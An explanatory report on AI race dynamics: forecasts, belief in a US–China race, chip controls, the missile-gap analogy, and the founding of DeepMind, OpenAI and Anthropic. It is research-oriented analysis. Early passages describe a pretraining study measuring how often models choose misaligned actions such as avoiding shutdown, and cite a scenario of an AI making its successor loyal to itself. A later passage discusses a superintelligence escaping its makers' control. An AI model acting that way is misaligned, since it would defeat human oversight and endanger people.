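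In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more got ordinary text with about 1% invented documents mixed in, such as news articles, research papers and stories. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions and behaving badly for one model, and behaving well for the other.

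The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. They based one situation on a passage in *AI 2027* where an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered about two thirds of the situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

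| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI made the models choose better, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter also removed neutral and positive discussion, so the harm can't be attributed to warnings alone. Adding bad examples had a fairly small effect, and none in situations the documents didn't cover. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

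AI companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After a version of this training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples throughout did slightly better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognise bad behaviour. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

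These models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and they chose between written options instead of acting. Tice and colleagues also couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random starting points. Their results give writers little reason to stop publishing warnings, since a single scenario is a tiny part of the training text, but they do suggest that AI companies should add examples of AI behaving well. Many of the helpful documents described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it, so they discussed the same dangers as the warnings.

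### How many months?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months short-timeline forecasts have accelerated AI by. The AI Futures Project did make a related estimate for tariffs, after the technology writer Azeem Azhar calculated that they could raise the cost of a leading data centre by 15–17%. It replied that the computing power used for the largest AI grows about fourfold each year, so the tariffs might delay advanced AI by a few months but probably no more.

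The same reasoning gives a rough figure for acceleration. If forecasts permanently raise the available computing power by a fraction x, each later level arrives earlier by

12 · ln(1 + x) / ln 4 months

where ln is the natural logarithm. To turn months into probability, take the research team's invented forecast from the start, which gave 50% to full automation between 2028 and 2035. Spread evenly, that is about 0.52 percentage points a month, so each month of acceleration moves about that much probability to before the end of 2027.

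| Extra computing power because of forecasts | Acceleration | Added probability of automation by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 months | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 1.9 months | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 3.5 months | 1.8 points |
| 100% | 6 months | 3.1 points |

Revenue and competition explain so much of the spending that 5% seems far more plausible than 50%. At 5%, all short-timeline forecasts together would bring advanced AI about two weeks sooner. This is a guess, and the evidence doesn't rule out a few months.

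In the break-even calculation with Taylor's values, about one month of acceleration would cancel the benefit of cutting takeover risk in the 2027 scenario by one percentage point. Less than two days would cancel the benefit of the research team's much smaller project.

Google's reported $1.5 billion for Mechanize is about 0.2% of the four large companies' planned spending for 2026. If the product helped AI progress as much as the same amount spent on computing power, it would bring advanced AI forward by about half a day. The effect could be much larger if better training environments make all of the companies' computing power more useful, or close to zero if Fleet and others would soon have sold AI companies something just as good.

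## Has belief in a race with China helped to create one?

Forecasts that AI will come soon have probably moved its arrival by a few weeks at most. A belief that China is racing to build it first could have a larger effect, because the Chinese government can see how Americans act on that belief and respond. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, gave an early warning of this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of a real race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that even if nobody is racing, such talk can make countries feel less secure, make it harder for them to discuss shared risks, and start a real race.

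For belief in a race to help create one, Americans have to believe that China is racing, respond by speeding up their own AI development or restricting China's, and so push China to try harder. There is plenty of evidence that Americans believe in the race and some that they have acted on that belief. There is much less evidence that China has responded by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, or the superintelligence that might follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

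### How Washington came to believe in a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, circulated in May 2025. He concluded that people and organisations associated with the US had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China was racing to superintelligence. In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as "power brokers". They used newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and officials' careers to trace who had used the race argument and what they wanted. One of the four summarised the paper in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

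This method can show who promoted the idea, but not what the US government would have done without it. The co-authors also have connections to the story. One edits Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded some of the organisations they discuss.

In Transformer's account, American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that same year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and told them OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8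 billion in 2024, while the defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited China when lobbying for more.

Some of the people who spread the idea of a race with China had no commercial interest in it. Under President Biden, some officials and researchers sincerely believed that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever got it first dominate everyone else. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded two research organisations that appear to have influenced the administration's thinking, as well as a scheme that placed AI specialists in government. The funder's aim was to prevent global catastrophes. So people who were planning for a hard scenario may have helped to spread the belief that makes it more likely.

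Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Lawfare reported that he thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected superintelligence about a year later and feared that a Chinese lead might result in a permanent totalitarian world regime.

Aschenbrenner's argument was partly about safety. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the US could use some of it to make AI safe. A country that is 18 months ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can stop for six months and still be first. He hoped that Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

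The argument for seeking a lead works only if seeking it doesn't make the rival speed up. If the US gains six months by working faster and China gains six months by reacting, both have less time and the US has no extra lead to use for safety. Whoever holds the lead must also want to use it that way. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and calls Aschenbrenner's account "performative", meaning that it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely by treating AI as a matter of national security.

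In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. In July 2025 the White House opened its AI Action Plan by announcing that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI. But by then the people in charge meant a race for market share, not a race to AGI. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defining victory as a world that runs on American technology.

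Officials have used the same race to justify both keeping chips from China and selling chips to it. That is a reason to doubt how much belief in the race causes, since people may be citing the race to support policies they already wanted. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that mentioning China can get anything done.

The evidence from regulation is also mixed. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would help China win the race, but they don't always succeed, and when they do, this argument isn't always the reason. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a 2025 proposal to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years, whose supporters said that the US would otherwise lose the race to China. Congress considered the proposal but did not enact it. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a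 website claiming that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill, but he said he did so because it singled out the largest models instead of the riskiest uses. A year later he signed a narrower safety law.

### Chip exports

The belief has had its clearest effect on US export controls. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Transformer reports that this policy came partly from the fear that whichever country reached AGI first would gain an irreversible advantage. In early 2025 the administration added the "diffusion rule", which limited access to US AI technology in most of the world.

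President Trump's administration announced plans to scrap that rule and later loosened other controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy such chips.

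China has responded by trying harder to do without American chips. In mid-2025 its government summoned Nvidia over an alleged hidden capability in the company's products. Nvidia denied the allegation. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected the dispute to lead to purchasing bans and a stronger push for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter US controls make a cornered China look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the Biden controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

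But China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone in Washington worried about AGI, and made it a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan a decade ago. The controls probably sped up an existing policy, as Ord suspects in *Broad Timelines*.

The controls also work against a race by making it harder for China to compete. In a debate covered by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended them by quoting the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who had said that money was never its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". So the controls may lower the chance of a close race in the next few years but raise it in the 2030s, when China may have good chips of its own. People could reasonably disagree about whether the controls were a mistake, depending on which period they care about more.

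### What China has said and done

Most of what the Chinese government publishes about AI concerns how to use it. Transformer reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of the government's AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which became useful over decades as people adopted them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes this attitude as instrumental, meaning that the party asks what AI can do for its goals five years from now.

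The Chinese government's actions fit this description. A serious state effort to build AGI would need to gather the country's computing power in one place, and the government has made no concerted move to do so. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that there have been no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project, and that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent. They argue that the actual race to AGI is among American companies, which use China to justify it.

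Some signs do suggest that China is racing. The five-year plan it released in March 2026 mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, but doesn't commit the government to a particular approach. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed.

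Chinese companies still spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba promised in early 2025 to spend about $53 billion on AI and cloud computing over three years, less than a tenth of what the four big American spenders planned for 2026 alone. However, Chinese companies might spend far more if they could buy the chips, so their low spending is weaker evidence of what they want to do than of what they can do.

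None of these signs shows that American race talk changed Chinese policy. Chinese companies could have taken up AGI because ChatGPT was a success, because customers wanted better models, or because their engineers read the same research as everyone else. The most direct evidence of an effect is a conversation at an AI conference in Shanghai, which Samm Sacks was attending when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark that Transformer reported second-hand, and it concerns safety rules rather than the speed of development, but it is the kind of reaction Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted.

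If this reaction is common, American talk of a race may first weaken the influence of China's more cautious officials and scientists. That loss of influence would be hard to see from outside until their advice was needed.

### US–China talks

The two governments have kept talking about AI throughout. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese officials have also made public commitments on safety. They supported the launch of a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, and later that year Premier Li Qiang announced a plan for global AI governance.

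After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The US said both sides had agreed to that name. China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), although Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of "Super Intelligence Dialogue". As of early October 2026, neither the channel nor the dialogue limited what either country could build. The day after the US announcement, Trump said his country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

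The talks are evidence against the simplest version of the self-fulfilling story, in which describing AI development as a race makes cooperation impossible. A race could still be under way, since the US and the Soviet Union negotiated for years while building more missiles.

### The security dilemma and the missile gap

Two countries that would both prefer safety can end up in an arms race through what political scientists call a "security dilemma". The steps one country takes to protect itself make another less safe, and the second country's response then seems to confirm the first's fears. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. AI seems to meet both conditions. Many people expect the first country with superintelligence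 to be able to disarm the others, and a data centre that designs medicines looks much like one that designs weapons.

The "missile gap" is a well-documented case of a false belief about a rival's weapons. In August 1958 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to deploy 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher figures than the CIA. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

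Then satellites photographed the Soviet launch sites, and by September 1961 US intelligence put the total at between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the US had. The US kept building anyway and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. After the crisis that followed, the Soviet Union built intercontinental missiles so quickly that by 1972 it had about 1,500, compared with 1,054 in the US.

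Robert McNamara, US defence secretary for most of this time, said in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967 that the US would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He also said that each side's build-up had set off a reaction by the other. But he defended the original decision, arguing that the US had known what the Soviet Union could build but not what it intended to build, and so had insured itself against the worst case.

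The AI case resembles the missile gap in some ways. People who stood to gain helped to spread fear of the gap, and Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology companies to earlier groups that used their privileged information to exaggerate foreign threats. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) includes an essay by the historian Lawrence Freedman on how domestic pressure can keep states locked in arms races. The American missile build-up continued after officials knew that the gap was false, so correcting a false belief may not reverse its effects.

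The parallel is weaker on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union was already building missiles, and its leaders had reasons other than American behaviour to want more, including the humiliation over Cuba. Nobody can say how many it would have built if American estimates had been correct in 1958. Khrushchev also created much of the false belief himself, whereas China's government has been playing down AGI. Missiles could also be counted using satellites. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so a false belief about AI could last much longer than three years.

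### The case for racing anyway

People who favour racing can accept most of this history and still draw McNamara's conclusion from it. Nobody in Washington can observe what Xi Jinping intends. Published plans that don't mention AGI don't rule out a secret programme, because China would leave it out of them. China's intentions could also change in a week, while data centres take years to build, so a government that waits for proof may start too late.

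Hawks can also argue that China has stayed close enough to take advantage of any American hesitation. Abiri reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that any American lead will therefore be too brief to justify giving up safety rules, but a gap that small also means that a US pause could quickly put China ahead. Newer figures suggest that the gap has not closed. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best model.

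The two possible mistakes also differ in severity. If the US races and China doesn't, the US wastes money and perhaps takes avoidable risks, but if China races and the US doesn't, the US could be permanently at China's mercy. The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb is a good example for the hawks. The fear was reasonable because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and the Allies had no firm proof that Germany was far from a bomb until they captured documents in Strasbourg in November 1944. Few people think the US should have waited for that proof before starting its own bomb program.

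A careful advocate of racing can allow for the scenario-shift effect of provoking a rival and still think racing is worth it. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, which questions the case for racing, divides that case into several claims. The last is that trying to build decisively powerful AI is the best way for the US to ensure that its values dominate, even if the attempt provokes its rivals.

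Some think faster AI development could make conflict less likely. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes conflicting views on whether the race itself or the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous. If the uncertain period is more dangerous, getting through it quickly might help. Sarah Kreps has argued in *Racing toward Clarity* that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

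The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. If he is right, persuading Americans to stop talking about a race would change little.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that it may matter enormously who gets superintelligence first, but argues that safety rules cost so little that they will hardly affect who wins, and might even help the US. On this view, someone can want the US to win and still support the Californian bill.

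### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they count against it. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. If both are true, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the US has to fear a Chinese one. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding a nuclear reply.

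They think the US could avoid a serious risk of war only if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, if the US could keep its project secret, or if China thought it could win. If China didn't understand, the US would have no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely, since the project would need enormous amounts of electricity and equipment. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that the US would have no spare time for safety, which was Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead. The US would also lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the work, but China would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

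The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more dangerous. An AI that could defeat every army would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. It would probably also have to improve extremely fast to give one country a decisive lead before rivals could copy it, leaving little time to check whether it was safe. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

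Some evidence points to a danger of war, but it comes from games. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies over several imagined years. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), cited by Katzke and Futerman, reports that players who were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. At one session, described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. Such games can show what experienced people consider plausible, but the moderators decide many of the consequences, and the players don't risk the losses of a real war.

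Rendall and colleagues take the danger of war seriously but are less sure of it. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, and they think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a self-interested government would build superintelligence. The US sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it instead if the US holds back. The US considers these two outcomes equally bad, so building is the smaller risk.

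China's reaction can reverse this result. Suppose that if China responds to the American project by racing, the US has only a 70% chance of finishing first, and the hurry raises its chance of losing control from 10% to 20%. (These added figures are invented.) The chance of a bad outcome is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%, instead of 10%. If r is the chance that China responds in this way, the overall risk from building is

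0.10 × (1 − r) + 0.44 × r

This is more than 20% when r is above about 29%. The table shows how the limit changes with the chance that China would build superintelligence if the US held back.

| Chance that China builds it if the US holds back | Building is less risky for the US if the chance of a Chinese response is below |
|---|---|
| 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 40% | 88% |
| Over 44% | Any chance, even 100% |

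On these figures, someone who thinks China would probably build superintelligence anyway should favour racing, however strongly China reacts, while someone who agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh about China's priorities should usually favour holding back. They could reach these opposite conclusions even if they shared the same fear of Chinese dominance and the same estimate of the technical danger, because they disagree about what China is trying to do. A risk of war would strengthen the case for restraint. In the original example, even if China did not race, an 11% chance that the project led to a ruinous war would cancel the advantage of building.

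Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to, as in Grace's mixed game. (They seem to have swapped two payoffs in their table, which as printed would make cooperation best whatever the rival did.) They propose verification, so that each side can check that the other has no project to build superintelligence. They think this is feasible because such a project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI.

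That may be too hopeful. The companies now closest to superintelligence are building it from the same models and data centres they use to serve customers. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build it on widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to monitor. They suggest starting with joint safety research, which could help even if nobody can verify a ban, because neither country gains if the other loses control of its AI.

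Katzke and Futerman's argument also can't persuade people who reject its starting point. Krishnan doesn't think AGI is imminent, so he has no reason to believe American AI will provoke a war or escape control. He can support a race for customers without wanting one for superintelligence. But the companies competing for those customers are also trying to build superintelligence, and a Chinese official who reads that America is racing for global dominance in AI may not distinguish between the two races.

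## Did founding safety-minded laboratories slow the race or widen it?

Three of the companies now trying to build superintelligence, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, began partly as attempts to make it safe. Their founders feared that somebody careless or power-hungry would build AGI first, so they tried to build it themselves. A careful developer could improve the outcome of a race, but one more developer could also make a hurried race more likely.

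### DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few scientists would admit to working on AGI. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as his top risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military uses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they then spent years asking for more independence, which Google refused.

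The sale of DeepMind gave Google, the company with the most money and computers, a leading AGI laboratory. It alarmed Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, who thought Google's co-founder Larry Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough.

Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of its founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, arranges them by date. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. That November, according to emails published by OpenAI, he planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the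 release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. But OpenAI was soon competing with DeepMind for staff. On the day OpenAI launched, in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined. OpenAI had offered its founding team $175,000 each, and the next day it raised each offer by $100,000. Two months later, Musk told Brockman that they must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

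Musk thought that the chance of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". McNamara defended the American missile build-up in much the same way. A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, but always overestimating rivals is the kind of lasting exaggeration that, in the feedback model, keeps the chance of a race high.

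By 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that within as little as four years a single overnight experiment might have a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Musk's car company Tesla, warned that OpenAI couldn't raise enough to compete with Google. If it kept publishing its research, he wrote, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Sutskever had reported six months earlier that DeepMind had already used one of OpenAI's algorithms.

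Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and the founders had also argued about who would control AGI. He left the board in February 2018. That December he said OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI wrote in its draft announcement that it had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit.

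OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google, so as Google's spending grew, OpenAI had to grow too. The founders' original fear gave them a reason to keep up, so they could end up racing without abandoning it.

### What the trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk testified that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Altman argued that OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims but left an antitrust question unresolved, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal and complained that nobody had ruled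 on the merits, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and nobody had asked it whether founding OpenAI made the world safer. But the testimony helps show what the founding led to. Musk started his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, and the judge remarked that despite the risks he described, he was building a company "in the exact same space". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified as an expert for Musk, recalled that Hassabis was also worried about competition and, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, had described a race that "they couldn't pull out of". Russell's account is second-hand, but it suggests that at least one founder who feared AGI felt unable to stop competing.

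### Anthropic and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need access to such models. It also hoped that a careful company at the frontier could influence other developers and governments, but acknowledged that building these models might speed up AI development.

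Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, holds a similar view about research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expects most effective safety work to happen when people can study systems much closer to being dangerous. If he is right, a laboratory that stays far behind the frontier loses much of its value.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. According to Altman, he got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

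Altman was talking about a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe because other people invented the methods that made modern AI possible. But the claim about DeepMind has some support because its founders met Peter Thiel, an important early investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. A commenter on the email archive adds that Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger, and met Bostrom in 2015. People who read such warnings may accept that AI will be enormously powerful but believe they could control it, and so see the warning as a reason to build it first.

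### The replaceability argument

Altman's email contains the beginning of an argument that many people at these companies have used since. In full, it needs three premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we try to.
2. If we stay out, it will arrive at about the same time.
3. If we take part, it is more likely to go well, because we may finish first instead of someone less careful, or because others will copy our safety work.

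The conclusion is that we should take part. Altman's email states only that AGI is coming anyway, which could be true even if his entry brought it forward by several years. The claim about timing is that entering has no scenario-shift effect on when AGI arrives, while the claim about going well is that entering has a good in-scenario effect.

OpenAI probably made Google release its technology sooner. Google's researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the company had a capable chatbot called LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But Google had initially chosen not to scale up language models aggressively, and it hadn't released LaMDA as a product for the general public. About ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google announced a rival called Bard, which suggests that it wasn't many years behind.

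Anthropic is the best example of a company holding back. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of this kind of product by perhaps half a year. This gives some support to the replaceability argument, but OpenAI, which released first, was itself founded because its founders were afraid of Google. If neither company had existed, such a product might have taken longer to reach the public.

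The belief that someone else will build AGI is partly self-fulfilling. Altman used it to justify founding OpenAI, and by 2021 OpenAI was one of the companies that made the same belief more reasonable for Anthropic's founders.

**Does a newcomer add a competitor or displace one?** No major developer seems to have dropped out because OpenAI or Anthropic entered the race. The closest case is Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, but Google already owned both. Some of the talent only moved, since OpenAI recruited Sutskever from Google and Anthropic took its founders from OpenAI, but Google and OpenAI both continued after those departures. Each new company also attracted its own investors. The Free Press Journal puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI since 2019 at more than $100 billion, though some of that money might have gone into AI anyway.

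Whether adding a competitor is worth it depends on how likely the newcomer is to win. Let w be the chance that the newcomer finishes first, D the number of percentage points by which its takeover risk is lower than the incumbent's, and h the number of points that extra hurry adds to the risk whoever wins. Joining the race lowers the overall risk if

w × D > h

Suppose the incumbent's takeover risk is 20% and the newcomer's is 10%. If the newcomer has a one in three chance of finishing first, joining the race reduces the overall risk as long as the extra hurry adds less than 3.3 percentage points. If the newcomer has no chance, as Musk thought about OpenAI in late 2018, any extra hurry increases the risk unless the incumbent learns something from the newcomer. If the incumbent copied enough safety work to cut its own risk from 20% to 18%, the limit would rise to 4.7 points for a newcomer with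 a one in three chance and to 2 points for one with no chance.

These figures are invented, and D is the hardest to estimate. Founders nearly always believe they are more careful than their rivals. In one email, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they feared that either he or Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship.

Some safety practices have spread among laboratories. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul to do something similar. Anthropic's example probably helped, although governments and outside researchers were also asking for such policies.

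In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025 OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protection. Rivals had copied Anthropic's promises, but their progress had also become a reason for Anthropic to weaken its own.

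Anthropic's reason for the change is understandable. If a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may overtake it, and it then loses its influence and its access to the best models. But a company that pauses only when it is well ahead will rarely pause in a close race, which is when rushing is most dangerous. If all the leading companies adopted this rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause. The change also makes it harder to argue that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, because the pledge was one of the clearest differences between them.

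In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". This response is probably the best evidence for Anthropic's theory of influence, since a company far behind the frontier could hardly have got it. But letting in evaluators is much easier than slowing down, and Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. Even if the companies agree to slow down, part of the benefit will come from slowing a race that their founding made more crowded.

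### Christiano's estimate

Safety researchers at these companies have rarely tried to quantify how much they sped up AI. Christiano did so for his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Christiano intended it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge unaided. The method also made chatbots more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

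He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

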